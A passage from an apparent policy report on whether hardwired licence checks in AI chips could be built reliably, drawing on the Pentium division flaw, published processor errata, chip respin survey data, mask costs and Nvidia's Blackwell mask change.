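Passing carries from digit to digit is slow, so the divider stores p as two numbers that add up to it, one of them holding the postponed carries. To find the right row of the table, the chip rounds each number down to a multiple of 1/8 and adds the results. The sum can be one row too low. This happened at step 8 of the division above. The remainder 3.9857 belongs in the row for 3.875, which contains the bad cell, but the rounded numbers added up to 3.75. The chip read the cell below, which correctly held 2, and did not read the bad cell until step 9.

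Edelman showed that every route to a bad cell passes through the top of the −1 or −2 region and then through the cell directly below the bad one. Following such a route requires runs of ones in both of the numbers that make up p. These runs take several steps to build and also require ones in the divisor. The four bits after the divisor's leading 1 must match one of five patterns, and the next six bits must all be ones. About one divisor in 200 qualifies, and even for those, only about one dividend in 43 million fails on average.

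Random testing had almost no chance of finding the flaw before tape-out. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, first published in 1995, calculates that a Pentium doing nothing but random divisions would make one such error every 75 minutes. A simulator running at a thousandth of that speed would need 52 days per error, and Intel also had to simulate the rest of the processor. Tests on first silicon had a better chance of finding it. A few hours of division would probably have been enough, provided that somebody compared billions of answers with those from another processor. After the news broke, the programmer Andreas Kaiser computed about 25 billion random reciprocals in a day and published 23 numbers whose reciprocals came out wrong.

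Random numbers were also a poor test, because divisors slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 fail much more often. Gwennap reports in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* that Coe estimated the failure rate for these divisors at one in 200,000. Edelman mentions a test program by the mathematician William Kahan that concentrates on such boundaries. But Pratt points out that engineers who believe a table cell is unreachable will not write a test for it.

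A fault's rarity would do little to protect a licence check. Coe needed only Kaiser's 23 numbers and about two weeks to build a model that could produce failing divisions on demand. An owner trying to get past a security block would also search for the pattern behind a failure, and could then deliberately trigger a fault that would never occur in ordinary use.

### How the table came to be wrong

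Intel blamed a copying error. Its engineers had computed the table correctly, according to the white paper quoted in *The Pentium Problem*, but the script that transferred it to the hardware left out a few entries. *Core Technologies* (1995), a *BYTE* magazine article, reports that five of the 1,066 entries were lost and that nobody checked the copy.

In December 2024 the engineer Ken Shirriff published a different explanation in *Intel's $475 million error*, after reading the table off the chip with a microscope. Shirriff found 16 missing entries along a line. Because the chip sometimes reads one row too low, the designers had to shift some of the boundaries in the table down by 1/8. The upper edge of the region for 2 should have stayed where it was, since the chip still needs the cells just beneath it, but Intel shifted that edge too. Eleven of the 16 empty cells do no harm, because other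 choices in the table happen to keep the remainder from reaching them. Pratt had already suspected this mistake from the pattern of wrong answers.

Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, gave a third account in *The Pentium Chronicles*. According to Colwell, the Pentium at first used the same table as the 486, but managers pressed for a smaller circuit shortly before release, and the engineers trimmed the table based on a faulty proof. In this account, the testers trusted the proof and did not test the change thoroughly. Shirriff objects that the 486 divided one bit at a time and had no such table. The Pentium's table also had eight unused rows, which anyone trying to save space would have removed first. Colwell worked in Oregon and the Pentium team in California, so Colwell may have heard the story second-hand.

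Shirriff's explanation has the best evidence, because the missing entries lie along a line and a script that lost entries by accident would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The objections to Colwell's story are convincing about the 486 and the late effort to save space, but they do not rule out a faulty proof. An engineer who had "proved" the wrong boundary would have left the same cells empty. Intel's account may be true in a narrow sense if, as Shirriff suspects, the "script" was the program that calculated the table and its mathematics was wrong.

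The Pentium had a circuit that read every cell of the table and computed a checksum, so that the factory could reject chips with a damaged table. This check would have caught an error in copying the table onto the chip, but the flawed Pentiums passed because the wrong boundary was in the table Intel had intended.

Intel corrected the flaw by filling all the unused cells with 2, which removed the misplaced edge. A table without that jagged edge also takes less circuitry, and the number of rows in use fell from 112 to 74. Gwennap reported at the time that the correction added circuitry and needed only new metal masks, but Shirriff's photographs of a corrected chip show fewer transistors in a completely different pattern, which suggests that Intel changed the base layers too.

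### From a quiet correction to a recall

Intel found the fault in its own testing in May or June 1994. The company thought it too rare to count as an erratum and prepared a corrected stepping without telling customers.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was meanwhile adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. The work ran on several computers, including a Pentium bought that March. On 4 October Nicely noticed that the Pentium's total differed from a 486's by far more than rounding could explain. Nicely had spent all summer tracing an earlier discrepancy to a compiler bug, and so suspected the software again, then the motherboard. By 22 October three Pentium machines had given the same wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while the 486s had given the right one. Another Pentium would only have repeated the error, so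 exposing it took a processor of a different design. A governance mechanism that exists in only one design would offer no such comparison.

Nicely telephoned Intel on 24 October. After six days without an explanation, he emailed roughly a dozen people. The trade paper *Electronic Engineering Times* printed the story on 7 November. By then, an Intel manager had told Nicely that the company knew of the fault and had samples of a corrected chip.

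Intel offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division, which angered people more than the flaw itself. To show that most users had little to fear, Intel published an analysis on 30 November estimating that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter one error every 27,000 years. On 12 December, IBM Research (1994) put the figure at one error every 24 days, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers.

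| Assumption | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division fails | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 9 million days | 24 days |

(Nine million days is nearer to 25,000 years than 27,000, but no computer lasts that long.)

IBM had good reason to estimate a higher failure rate, because people do not divide random numbers. A computer that works out 4.1 − 1.1 gets a result slightly below 3, and such numbers are among the divisors that can trigger the flaw. Pratt started from the number 1, applied arithmetic operations at random and found a failure about once in 4 million divisions, a higher rate even than IBM's. But the failure rate was the smaller part of the disagreement between IBM and Intel. Their estimates differed by a factor of 90 on the failure rate and by a factor of 4,200 on the number of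 divisions.

On that second point, IBM's estimate is hard to believe. It assumed that a user spends 15 minutes a day recalculating continuously, at about 5,000 divisions a second. Gwennap replied that most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second and mostly repeat earlier divisions, which cannot produce new errors. IBM also sold a competing processor. Nicely thought Intel's estimate was closer to the truth, although he had more reason than most to complain. Two machines with flawed chips stayed in public use at his workplace for five years, and nobody collected the reward offered for showing that the flaw had caused an error in ordinary work.

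On 20 December Intel gave in and announced in a *Form 8-K* (1994), a notice to investors, that it would replace flawed Pentiums on request, at a cost it could not yet specify. Its chief executive, Andrew Grove, apologised for seeming "arrogant and uncaring", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip*. Grove also warned that testing could not find every error in such a complex chip. In January Intel announced a pre-tax charge of $475 million, which its *1994* annual report attributes to replacing and writing off the processors. Intel still made a profit of $372 million that quarter, according to The Moscow Times' *'Minor' Chip Flaw*.

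### How many chips came back

Gwennap estimated in late December that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million flawed chips. By April the estimate was 5.5 million computers, Hill (1995) reported in *Computers*, written for the *Wall Street Journal*. Owners had returned fewer than 10 percent of the chips, or about half a million. Intel would not release figures, so Hill relied on computer makers and retailers. Large companies were returning about a quarter of their chips, and home users 1 to 3 percent at most. About 5 million flawed Pentiums were still with their owners four months after Intel had offered to replace them all free.

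Most owners evidently decided that the fault was not worth opening the computer to replace the chip. The low return rate did little harm because people who kept a flawed Pentium bore the risk themselves, unlike owners of a chip whose licence check fails open.

Intel also had to make sure that customers who received a new chip returned the old one. Customers who installed the replacement themselves had to supply a credit card number, and Intel would charge them for the processor if the old chip did not arrive within 30 days. Intel's *Pentium® Processor Replacement Program* (1998) shows that the scheme was still running in May 1998. Intel ground up the returned chips for their metal, partly to make sure they did not reach another user.

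Intel's $475 million charge is a poor guide to the cost of replacing a chip in a customer's computer. About half of it, according to Hill, was for 1.5 million flawed chips that Intel had not yet sold, or nearly $160 each. The other half was based on a forecast made before most of the returns, and Hill thought the low return rate might let Intel reverse part of the charge. Dividing the full $475 million by the half million chips returned gives $950 a chip, nearly four times Gwennap's estimate of $250 for an exchange, which consisted of $150 for the chip and $100 for shipping and service.

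### Why Intel could not patch the Pentium

The Pentium's division table was a pattern of transistors, and the microcode that carried out its instructions was in ROM, so Intel had nowhere to load a correction. In the Pentium Pro of 1995, Intel added a small memory that could hold up to 60 replacement microcode steps. Firmware loads them each time the computer starts. Intel had designed this feature to debug and test its own chips, and after the division flaw it recognised that the feature could also correct chips already sold. In the Pentium, a patch of this kind might have let Intel rewrite the division instruction to avoid the table's bad cells.

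Coe, Cleve Moler and Terje Mathisen developed a way for software to work around the fault, with Intel's help. Before each division, the program checks whether the divisor has one of the bit patterns that could trigger the fault. If so, it multiplies both the divisor and the dividend by 15/16, which gives the divisor a safe bit pattern and leaves the quotient the same. Gwennap expected the check to slow programs by less than 5 percent, while Nicely thought the slowdown might reach 20 percent. Someone also had to recompile every program and distribute the new version to its users. For an old program, the usual remedy was to switch off the floating-point unit, the part of the chip containing the divider, which could make the program five or ten times slower.

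### What a small circuit does and does not guarantee

The Pentium's designers had many of the advantages people expect from a small security block. The table was tiny, and the method was more than 30 years old. Other companies had already built dividers that used it, and published papers explained the adjustment that Intel got wrong. Intel still put the boundary in the wrong place. Petrie's blocks would be larger and do more, so their size alone is no reason to expect them to be correct.

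However, a small circuit is easier to analyse. Coe reconstructed the divider without seeing inside the chip, and a computer-checked proof that p always stays within (8/3)d would have exposed the bad cells before manufacture. Pratt warns that a proof checked only by hand can do more harm than good, because people who trust it stop looking for mistakes. His warning fits Colwell's story, whether or not the story is true.

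The Pentium flaw cannot show how often small circuits are wrong, because it was chosen for its fame. It is famous because Intel handled it badly and because anyone could reproduce it on a home computer. Intel's 1995 list for the Pentium contained 21 errata, including the division flaw. The other 20 led to no comparable recall.

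## What published errata say about defects in shipped processors

The 20 Pentium errata that caused no recall are more typical of design mistakes than the division flaw. Manufacturers publish lists of errata for system builders and programmers, and these lists are the main public record of design mistakes in processors that have been sold. Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) wrote that almost every modern processor had tens or even hundreds of design errors. These numbers describe whole processors, and a licence check would be a very small part of one, which limits their use as an argument against hardwired rules.

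### One entry, line by line

In May 2025, AMD added erratum 1595 to the errata list for its EPYC 9005 server processors (AMD, 2025). The mistake is in the eSPI controller, a circuit that exchanges messages with small management chips on the motherboard.

| Part of the entry | What AMD reports |
|---|---|
| Description | When a request from a management chip fails, the controller does not send back the code that means "unsuccessful". A request can fail because it runs out of time or because no part of the system accepts it. |
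| Potential effect | The system may lose the request. |
| Suggested workaround | Set the time limit to its maximum. This does nothing for requests that no part of the system accepts. |
| Fix planned | Yes |

The mistake appears only after something else has gone wrong, so engineers have to think of that situation before they can test it. A licence check would have to handle similar situations, such as a dip in power while a block is verifying a signature. The workaround for erratum 1595 is partial, and it is possible only because the designers had made the time limit adjustable.

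AMD does not say how large the controller is, how long the mistake went unnoticed or how many customers it affects. Its entries have no place for this information, though anyone estimating the risk for a different circuit would need it.

### Errata in current server processors

AMD publishes a separate errata list for each of the two versions of its EPYC 9005 series. For the version with compact Zen 5c cores, it listed 26 errata in January 2025 and 45 by July. For the version with Zen 5 cores, AMD (2025) listed 37 in March. The list for the older 9004 series has 66 errata. AMD (2025) added 23 of them, about a third, in November 2025, after two and a half years without an update.

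Most of these mistakes are minor. Judging by their titles, 13 of the 45 Zen 5c errata concern performance counters or sampling, which programmers use to measure how a program uses the chip, and another nine concern error logs. AMD reports that one counter "counts incorrectly in unpredictable ways", and the company offers no workaround or fix.

Counters and logs matter for governance because any mechanism that measures or reports a chip's use is a counter or a log. Manufacturers can tolerate a wrong performance counter because programs still produce the right answers. Engineers would test a licence meter more carefully, but a regulator who wants to save money by using the counters already on the chip should check the errata first.

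Some errata carry over from earlier designs. Thirteen of the 45 Zen 5c errata appear under the same number in the list for the 9004 series. Of the 66 errata for the 9004 series, 63 apply to both revisions of the chip. AMD plans to fix erratum 1595 and erratum 1596, in which the same controller can lose the earlier of two messages, but nearly every other entry for the 9005 series is marked "No fix planned".

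Intel used to correct more of its errata in silicon. *Intel Releases Pentium Errata List* (Microprocessor Report, 1995) marks 11 of the first 12 entries for a later version of the Pentium as "fixed" and gives the stepping that corrected each one. Gwennap reported that when the Pentium Pro went on sale later that year with 30 known problems, the current stepping had already fixed 10 of them.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. AMD deletes errata from early revisions once it has resolved them, so unfixed errata make up more of its lists. The lists therefore cannot show what share of its mistakes AMD has corrected in the circuit. Manufacturers also have less reason to change the circuit now that microcode and firmware can work around many errata.

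### RemembERR: 14 years of lists

*RemembERR* collected the errata lists for the first 12 generations of Intel's Core processors and for AMD processors since 2008. The lists had 2,563 entries, many of which described the same mistake in another chip. Merging the repeats reduced Intel's 2,057 entries to 743 distinct errata and AMD's 506 to 385. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on testing processors, gives a total of more than 2,600 errata for the two companies. That is close to the figure before merging, so it probably counts many mistakes several times.

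Two researchers then classified every erratum by what triggers it, the operating mode in which it occurs and its effect. They worked independently, settled their disagreements over seven rounds and spent about 30 hours each.

Some errata survived through 11 processor generations. A manufacturer may leave a harmless mistake unfixed for years, and engineers who reuse a circuit copy its mistakes. They would probably reuse a security block from one chip to the next too. Each new chip would give testers another chance to find a mistake in the block, but the number of affected chips would keep growing until they did.

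Forty-nine percent of the errata require at least two types of trigger at once, so a test that varies one condition at a time would miss them. The most common triggers are writes to configuration registers, changes of power state, and throttling, in which the chip slows down to save power or avoid overheating. More than two-thirds of the errata occur in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the processor with others) or require a mode reserved for firmware.

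A small licence check would avoid much of this because it would have no virtual machines to manage and few settings to combine. But it would still have to keep or clear its usage allowance correctly every time the chip around it reset, slept or slowed down, and these are the events that most often expose mistakes in processors.

The manufacturers suggest no workaround for 35.9 percent of Intel's errata and 28.1 percent of AMD's. Together, these are about 375 of the 1,128 errata, or one in three. This share overstates the harm, because a manufacturer has little reason to devise a workaround for a performance counter that miscounts. AMD's lists for the 9005 series give "unpredictable system behavior" as the effect of three errata, and note for all three that system software may contain a workaround. A licence check made only of gates would have no software of its own in which to put such a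 workaround.

### How many errata affect security

In *SPECS*, Hicks, Sturton and colleagues (2015) read 301 errata for AMD processors made between 2006 and 2013 and judged 28 of them (9 percent) critical to security. They counted an erratum as critical only if it let ordinary software read or control parts of the processor that only the operating system should control. If a description was vague about the trigger, they counted the erratum only if they believed that a user's program or a virtual machine could trigger it.

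In 13 of the 28, the processor in effect ignores a security-related command from privileged software. For example, it may keep using old address translations after the operating system has instructed it to discard them. These cases are the closest in the data to a licence check that permits use when it malfunctions.

Their 9 percent is the share of errata that endanger security, not the share that lie in security features. Judging again by titles and descriptions, five of the 45 Zen 5c errata (11 percent) involve a security feature. Three of them concern confidential virtual machines, which keep their data secret even from the server's operator. AMD describes none of the five as a way for an attacker to get in.

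AMD's erratum 1608 resembles the mistake that a regulator would fear. AMD's processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The instruction that updates the table should reject a two-megabyte page whose address is not a multiple of two megabytes, but it accepts the page and reports success. A later instruction catches the error and stops with a fault. AMD has no workaround and plans no fix. The 9004 series has the same mistake, which AMD added to that series' errata list in November 2025, almost three years after the list first appeared.

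*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) sorts the security bugs that contestants found into seven classes. Many came from mishandling secret data, control logic or error conditions. Contest designs are not a sample of products, so these results cannot update the 9 percent figure for security mistakes' share of errata.

Errata lists can also omit security flaws that become public by other routes. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* covers RMPocalypse, an attack on competitor AMD's confidential virtual machines. Two researchers at ETH Zurich published the attack in October 2025. AMD updated its errata list for the 9004 series the next month, but none of the list's 66 titles refers to the attack. Counting security errata therefore probably underestimates the number of security flaws.

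### From a whole chip to one small circuit

Published errata are compatible with most small circuits being correct, so a small governance circuit will not necessarily have an erratum even though almost every complex chip does. Suppose a processor consists of 1,000 small circuits and has 45 known errata. Even if each erratum is in a different circuit, 955 circuits have none. Many errata also arise between circuits, when two that work separately fail in combination.

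The number of errata per transistor depends heavily on the chip, so the rate for one chip can't be applied to a circuit of any size. The Pentium had 3.1 million transistors and 21 errata. A 2012 Core i7 had 1.4 billion transistors, according to *Hardware Bugs and Fuzzing*, an MIT lecture (Yan, 2025). At the Pentium's rate, that chip would have had about 9,500 errata, but *RemembERR* found only 743 across 12 generations of Core processors. Much of the growth in transistors went into memory and extra copies of the same core, which add few new opportunities for mistakes. A small circuit designed from scratch therefore probably has more mistakes per transistor than a large modern chip.

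All these counts come from general-purpose processors. AI chips repeat a few circuits many times, so errata per transistor would be an even worse guide for AI chips.

The number of bugs in a design may depend more on how new it is than on how big it is. CHERIoT-Ibex is a version of Ibex, a small open-source processor core, with an added security extension that attaches permissions to every memory address a program uses. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) reports around 30 bugs, nearly all of them in the extension rather than the older circuitry. The worst could let an attacker obtain wider permissions than the system had granted. The design was still immature, and the researchers expected that intensive simulation would have found some of the bugs anyway. A licence check would also be a new feature in the first chip to carry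 it, and a similar bug there could let an owner raise a block's allowance without a licence.

*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) describes the mistakes in a single cryptographic circuit, which is more like a security block than a whole processor is. Its developer, working with a language model, announced zero failures after about 84,000 checks. Longer runs then exposed a bug, which was misdiagnosed twice. Another fault, which looked for months like unreliable driver software, came from a register that kept an old value through a reset. In a licence check, the same mistake could preserve an old random number or an unspent allowance.

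The accelerator ran on a reprogrammable chip, so its developer could load a corrected circuit. One project built with a language model is weak evidence of how often such faults occur, but it does show that a small circuit can pass tens of thousands of checks and still contain a mistake.

The number of known errata also depends on how hard people look. Dan Luu once worked for a company that made Intel-compatible processors and also tested Intel's own. In *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*, Luu recalls being surprised at how many bugs the company could find. Outsiders may find bugs even after the manufacturer has tested thoroughly. *ISAAC* notes that tests can exercise nearly all of a design and still miss rare sequences of events. A short list of errata may mean that a circuit is good or that few people have examined it. If the circuit is a licence check, it could also mean that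 people who found a way past it kept quiet.

Companies' publishing practices also distort the record of defects. Gwennap complained that in 1995 Intel's main competitors did not publish their errata, which made Intel look worse than companies that may have had just as many. Intel reserves the right to remove errata from a list once it stops making a stepping, although Luu quotes its assurance that they remain available on request.

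The lists also leave out mistakes in the specification itself. Yan gives the example of SYSRET, an instruction that returns control from the operating system to an ordinary program. If the return address is invalid, AMD's processors raise the fault after giving up the operating system's privileges, but Intel's raise it before. An attacker can use this on Intel's chips to overwrite the operating system's memory. Intel does not count this behavior as an erratum because the chips do what its manual specifies.

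### Records that would settle the question

Errata lists record mistakes, but calculating how often circuits have mistakes also requires a record of the circuits that had none. For each circuit, a useful record would give the number of gates, whether the design was new or reused, how much testing it received, and which mistakes engineers found before and after sale. Anyone could then look up how often a signature checker of about 10,000 gates had shipped with a mistake, and how often that mistake had no workaround.

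At least one company has kept a partial record of its processor bugs. *VLSI CPU Bugs* (Supnik, 1991), an internal memo at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, compared four of the company's processors. It recorded each bug's type, how engineers diagnosed it and the round of manufacture in which they fixed it. In one case, an instruction checked all 32 bits of a value when it should have checked only the lowest three. Digital apparently amended the manual to match the chip, so the mistake would not have counted as an erratum, but the memo still recorded it.

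Companies that design AI chips probably have similar records for the circuits they reuse. A legislature could ask for their records on signature checkers, boot ROMs and usage counters before requiring a hardwired licence check.

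## How often a new chip must be remade, and what that costs

Errata lists leave out the mistakes that engineers find before a chip goes on sale. Engineers find many of these in first silicon, and the manufacturer corrects them with a respin. Nearly every project now needs at least one respin. In the Siemens survey, the share of projects that succeeded with first silicon fell from 14.4 percent in 2024 to 5 percent in 2026.

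A respin is the last chance to correct a mistake in a hardwired licence check before customers own the chip. New masks for an advanced chip cost tens of millions of dollars, and the delay can cost much more.

### What the survey counts

Siemens EDA, the part of Siemens that sells chip-design software, has run the survey since 2007. Of the 604 participants in its *2026 Functional Verification Study*, 284 worked on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits can be reprogrammed after manufacture. The other 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits, which the survey calls IC/ASIC. The 5 percent figure refers to this second group, so it represents about 16 people.

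For a random sample of 320, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, which would put the true figure between 2.6 and 7.4 percent. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) gave a margin of 3 points for its larger sample of 1,492 participants. The fall from 14.4 percent is very unlikely to be chance. Even if only half of the 597 participants in 2024 worked on fixed circuits, random sampling would produce a fall this large less than once in 1,000 surveys.

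The percentage is a share of the people who answered, not of chips. Two engineers who answer about the same failed project add two responses, and a large project employs more engineers who might answer.

Siemens EDA also has an interest in the result, because it sells tools meant to prevent respins. It writes the questions and analyses the answers, while a separate firm, Wilson Research Group, carries out the survey. According to Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, in 2024 the company kept its sales teams' customer list out of the sample to avoid bias. This precaution is sensible, but it does not affect how the company presents the results. In *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, published by Siemens, Foster calls the 2024 figure the lowest in more than 20 years and ends by recommending Siemens software.

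### Why earlier years are hard to compare

| Year | How Siemens found participants | Participants | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Industry lists | 1,492 | 32% |
| 2022 | Industry lists | 980 | 24% |
| 2024 | Sample provider | 597 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | Sample provider | 604 | 5% |

The rate had been steady before this. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts it between 30 and 33 percent from 2010 to 2020, except in 2018, when it was 26 percent.

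The table seems to show a collapse from 32 to 5 percent in six years, but Siemens changed its method halfway through. Until 2022 it recruited from industry lists, including the members of its own training site, Verification Academy. Since 2024 a sample provider, a company that supplies survey participants, has found people and checked that they have relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent, even though the wording of the repeated questions stayed the same. (The company's report on the 2024 survey had said that the sample came from industry lists. The later paper is more likely to be right, since its purpose was to explain the change.)

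The new method seems to have reached more people responsible for whole systems. They may be more likely to know about a respin that fixed a power or firmware problem than a specialist who tested one circuit. The reported success rate could then fall without any change in the chips. Members of a verification training site may also work for companies that are unusually careful about verification.

Surveys that used the same method are the safest to compare. The rate fell from 32 to 24 percent under the old method and from 14.4 to 5 percent under the new one, so the decline is probably real. The change in method may account for some of the drop between 2022 and 2024, but how much is unknown.

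The 2026 survey also had a large share of participants who design processors and AI accelerators. These chips are difficult to design, so a larger share of them would lower the average even if no type of chip had become harder to get right. This makes the 2026 figure more relevant to AI chips but less representative of the whole industry.

Foster thinks the problem is worst among "system companies" such as carmakers and cloud providers, which used to buy chips and now design their own. Several large AI developers have done the same. A company with little experience of designing chips would probably have little experience of building a licence check either.

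### Why projects need a respin

A respin doesn't always mean that the logic was wrong. SemiWiki lists the five most common causes in the 2022 survey, in order:

1. logic or functional flaws
2. analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals
3. power consumption
4. clocking, the timing signals that keep the circuit in step
5. yield, the share of manufactured chips that work

A respin can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Logic was still a major cause in 2026, and participants also reported problems with firmware, safety, security and timing. Siemens does not attribute the fall in first-silicon success to any one of these.

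Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another design-software company, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that treats its first chips as prototypes will report a respin even if everything went as expected.

Schirrmeister also attributes 70 percent of respins to design errors caused by changes in the specification. That claim probably merges two answers, because Siemens' *Part 12*, on the 2022 results, treats design errors and specification problems as separate causes of logic flaws. Specification changes are still a serious risk for governance mechanisms. If Congress amended a rule while engineers were building it into a circuit, the engineers might have to redo the work or send an outdated version to the factory.

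The 5 percent figure, like an errata count, describes whole chips and is weak evidence about a single small circuit. Correct circuits do not guarantee a working chip. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can fail even when every formal property has passed.

Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) reports that in both 2014 and 2016, smaller designs were less likely than larger ones to achieve first-silicon success. Analog circuits may be part of the reason. In 2022, nearly half of designs with fewer than a million gates needed a respin because of an analog problem. Most of a security block is ordinary digital logic, but a random number generator usually depends on physical noise, so its design is closer to analog and harder to simulate. Petrie's alternative block, which uses a counter instead, would avoid that problem.

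Lack of time also causes mistakes. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, told Semiconductor Engineering that on project after project, his staff find faults in error handling within two or three weeks, and that the faults are there because the designers ran out of time. A licence check consists largely of error handling, because it has to refuse forged, expired, repeated and incomplete licences.

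Testing misses many mistakes when engineers expect to be able to correct them later. In the 2024 survey, 87 percent of FPGA projects had at least one non-trivial bug that reached production, and 60 percent had two or more. The rate is probably lower for chips whose circuits can't be changed after manufacture, because FPGA teams can load a corrected circuit later and so have less need to be careful.

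### How engineers carry out a respin

After correcting the RTL, engineers have to repeat the simulations and the layout checks before the factory makes new masks. They then test the new chips from the beginning.

How long the factory takes to make a corrected chip depends on which layers change. A wafer, the silicon disc on which the factory prints many chips at once, typically takes about three months to go through an advanced process. Because the metal layers come last, a cautious company holds back some wafers once the transistors are finished. If the correction needs only new wiring, the factory can complete those wafers with new metal masks and save several weeks. If it needs new transistors, the held wafers cannot be used and the factory must start again with blank silicon.

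Four possible mistakes in a security block show the difference:

| Mistake | Correction | Likely masks |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong bit in the stored public key | Change the ROM contents | Metal only, if the wiring sets the contents |
| The block keeps its old random number after accepting a licence | Add a few gates to replace the number | Metal only, if there are spare gates nearby |
| The usage meter is one bit too narrow | Add storage and arithmetic for one more bit | Metal only with suitable spares, otherwise base layers too |
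| A path through the chip has no block guarding it | Add a whole block | Base and metal layers |

The second and third corrections are harder in Petrie's design because the chip has thousands of blocks. Each faulty block needs its own spare gates close by, since a long detour in the wiring could make a signal arrive too late. A hundred spare gates for each of 10,000 blocks would take only 4 million transistors, or 0.005 percent of a chip with 80 billion. The fourth mistake is the most expensive to correct, because no reasonable number of spare gates could replace a 40,000-transistor block.

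### What masks cost, and how long the wait can be

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), although the number no longer matches any particular dimension of the circuit. A smaller number means a newer process. Prices are confidential, so public figures are estimates. Most of those below come from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Process | Full mask set |
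|---|---|
| 90 to 45 nm | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| 28 nm | More than $1 million |
| 7 nm | More than $10 million |
| 5 nm | Probably $10 million to $40 million, judging by the rows above and below |
| 3 nm | Up to about $40 million |
| 2 nm | Probably more than at 3 nm |

Foster's estimate for 3 nm, "tens of millions of dollars", is consistent with this. Wafer prices give a rough guide to mask costs at 2 nm. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) relays a press report that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, would charge $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, puts the increase over 3 nm at about 66 percent, which implies roughly $18,000 for a 3 nm wafer. If mask prices rose by the same proportion, a 2 nm set would cost about $66 million, but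 mask and wafer prices may not move together.

Masks are a small part of what a new chip costs. The same press report, citing TrendForce, put the cost of developing a 2 nm chip at $725 million. (Sims takes this to be the cost of building a factory, but an advanced factory costs many times that.) Even a $66 million mask set would be 9 percent of the development cost.

The delay may matter more than the cost of new masks, especially if the factory is full. AI chips moved from 4 nm to 3 nm processes between late 2025 and 2026, and Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, describes acute shortages of 3 nm capacity. A company that loses its production slot because of a faulty design may have to wait for another. Nvidia introduces a new generation of data-centre chips every year, so a delay of five or six months could use up half the time before the next one. Foster warns that one respin can make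 a company miss an entire product cycle.

### Nvidia's Blackwell mask change

The best-documented recent case is Blackwell, the generation of AI chips that Nvidia was preparing to sell in 2024. Nvidia changed the chip's mask because too many of the manufactured chips did not work. In its report for the quarter ending 28 July, it told investors that it had made the change "to improve production yield".

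Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the chip had needed no functional changes, Quartz reported. In October, Huang admitted that the cause was a design flaw and "100% Nvidia's fault", according to a Reuters report cited in *'100% Nvidia's Fault'* (Shibu, 2024). He said the chip worked, but the flaw made the yield low. The design mistake therefore appeared as a large number of manufacturing defects. Customers would not have seen an erratum, because chips that passed the factory's tests worked as specified.

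Blackwell joins two large pieces of silicon through small pieces called bridge dies. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges, the top few metal layers of the main chip and the bumps that connect it to its package. If the rumours are right, Nvidia kept the transistors and replaced only some of the masks. The article also reported that TSMC was short of packaging capacity for the new design, so the respin may not explain the whole delay.

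Estimates of that delay range from one month to three or more. In August, CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* relayed reports of three months or more. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* later reported that complete servers would ship only about a month late. Both could be right, because the server schedule may have allowed time for late chips. Nvidia never acknowledged more than a small delay. It had promised shipments in the second half of the year, and Fortune (2024) noted that the new date, in Nvidia's fourth quarter, was at the late end of that period.

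Nvidia set aside $908 million that quarter for unsellable inventory and for materials it had ordered but would not need. It attributed this "primarily" to low-yielding Blackwell material, so Blackwell's share was presumably between $450 million and $908 million. Some losses of this type are normal for a company of Nvidia's size, and it had set aside $576 million in the same quarter a year earlier, before Blackwell. But even $450 million is more than ten times the price of a full 3 nm mask set.

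Nvidia probably lost few sales, because customers kept buying Hopper, its previous generation. Revenue for the quarter was a record $30.0 billion, and it reached $44.1 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*. A smaller company without a popular older chip would have had less to sell while it waited for the new one.

### A licence check that fails in first silicon

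Suppose a company designs a 3 nm AI accelerator that it expects to sell for $1 billion a month. (Nvidia's data-centre computing products brought in about $7.5 billion a month in mid-2024.) Its engineers test the first chips and find that the security blocks accept the same licence repeatedly. The correction could use spare gates and change only the metal masks, or it could need a full mask set.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

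- Metal masks alone cost half as much as the full set.
- The company scraps 500 finished wafers in the first case and 2,000 in the second, at $18,000 each.
- The metal-only respin takes two months and the full one five, including redesign and testing.
- Customers postpone four-fifths of the delayed purchases and cancel the rest.
- The company keeps 75 percent of its revenue after production costs, as Nvidia did in mid-2024.

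| | Metal masks only | Full mask set |
|---|---|---|
| New masks | $20 million | $40 million |
| Scrapped wafers | $9 million | $36 million |
| Sales delayed | $2 billion | $5 billion |
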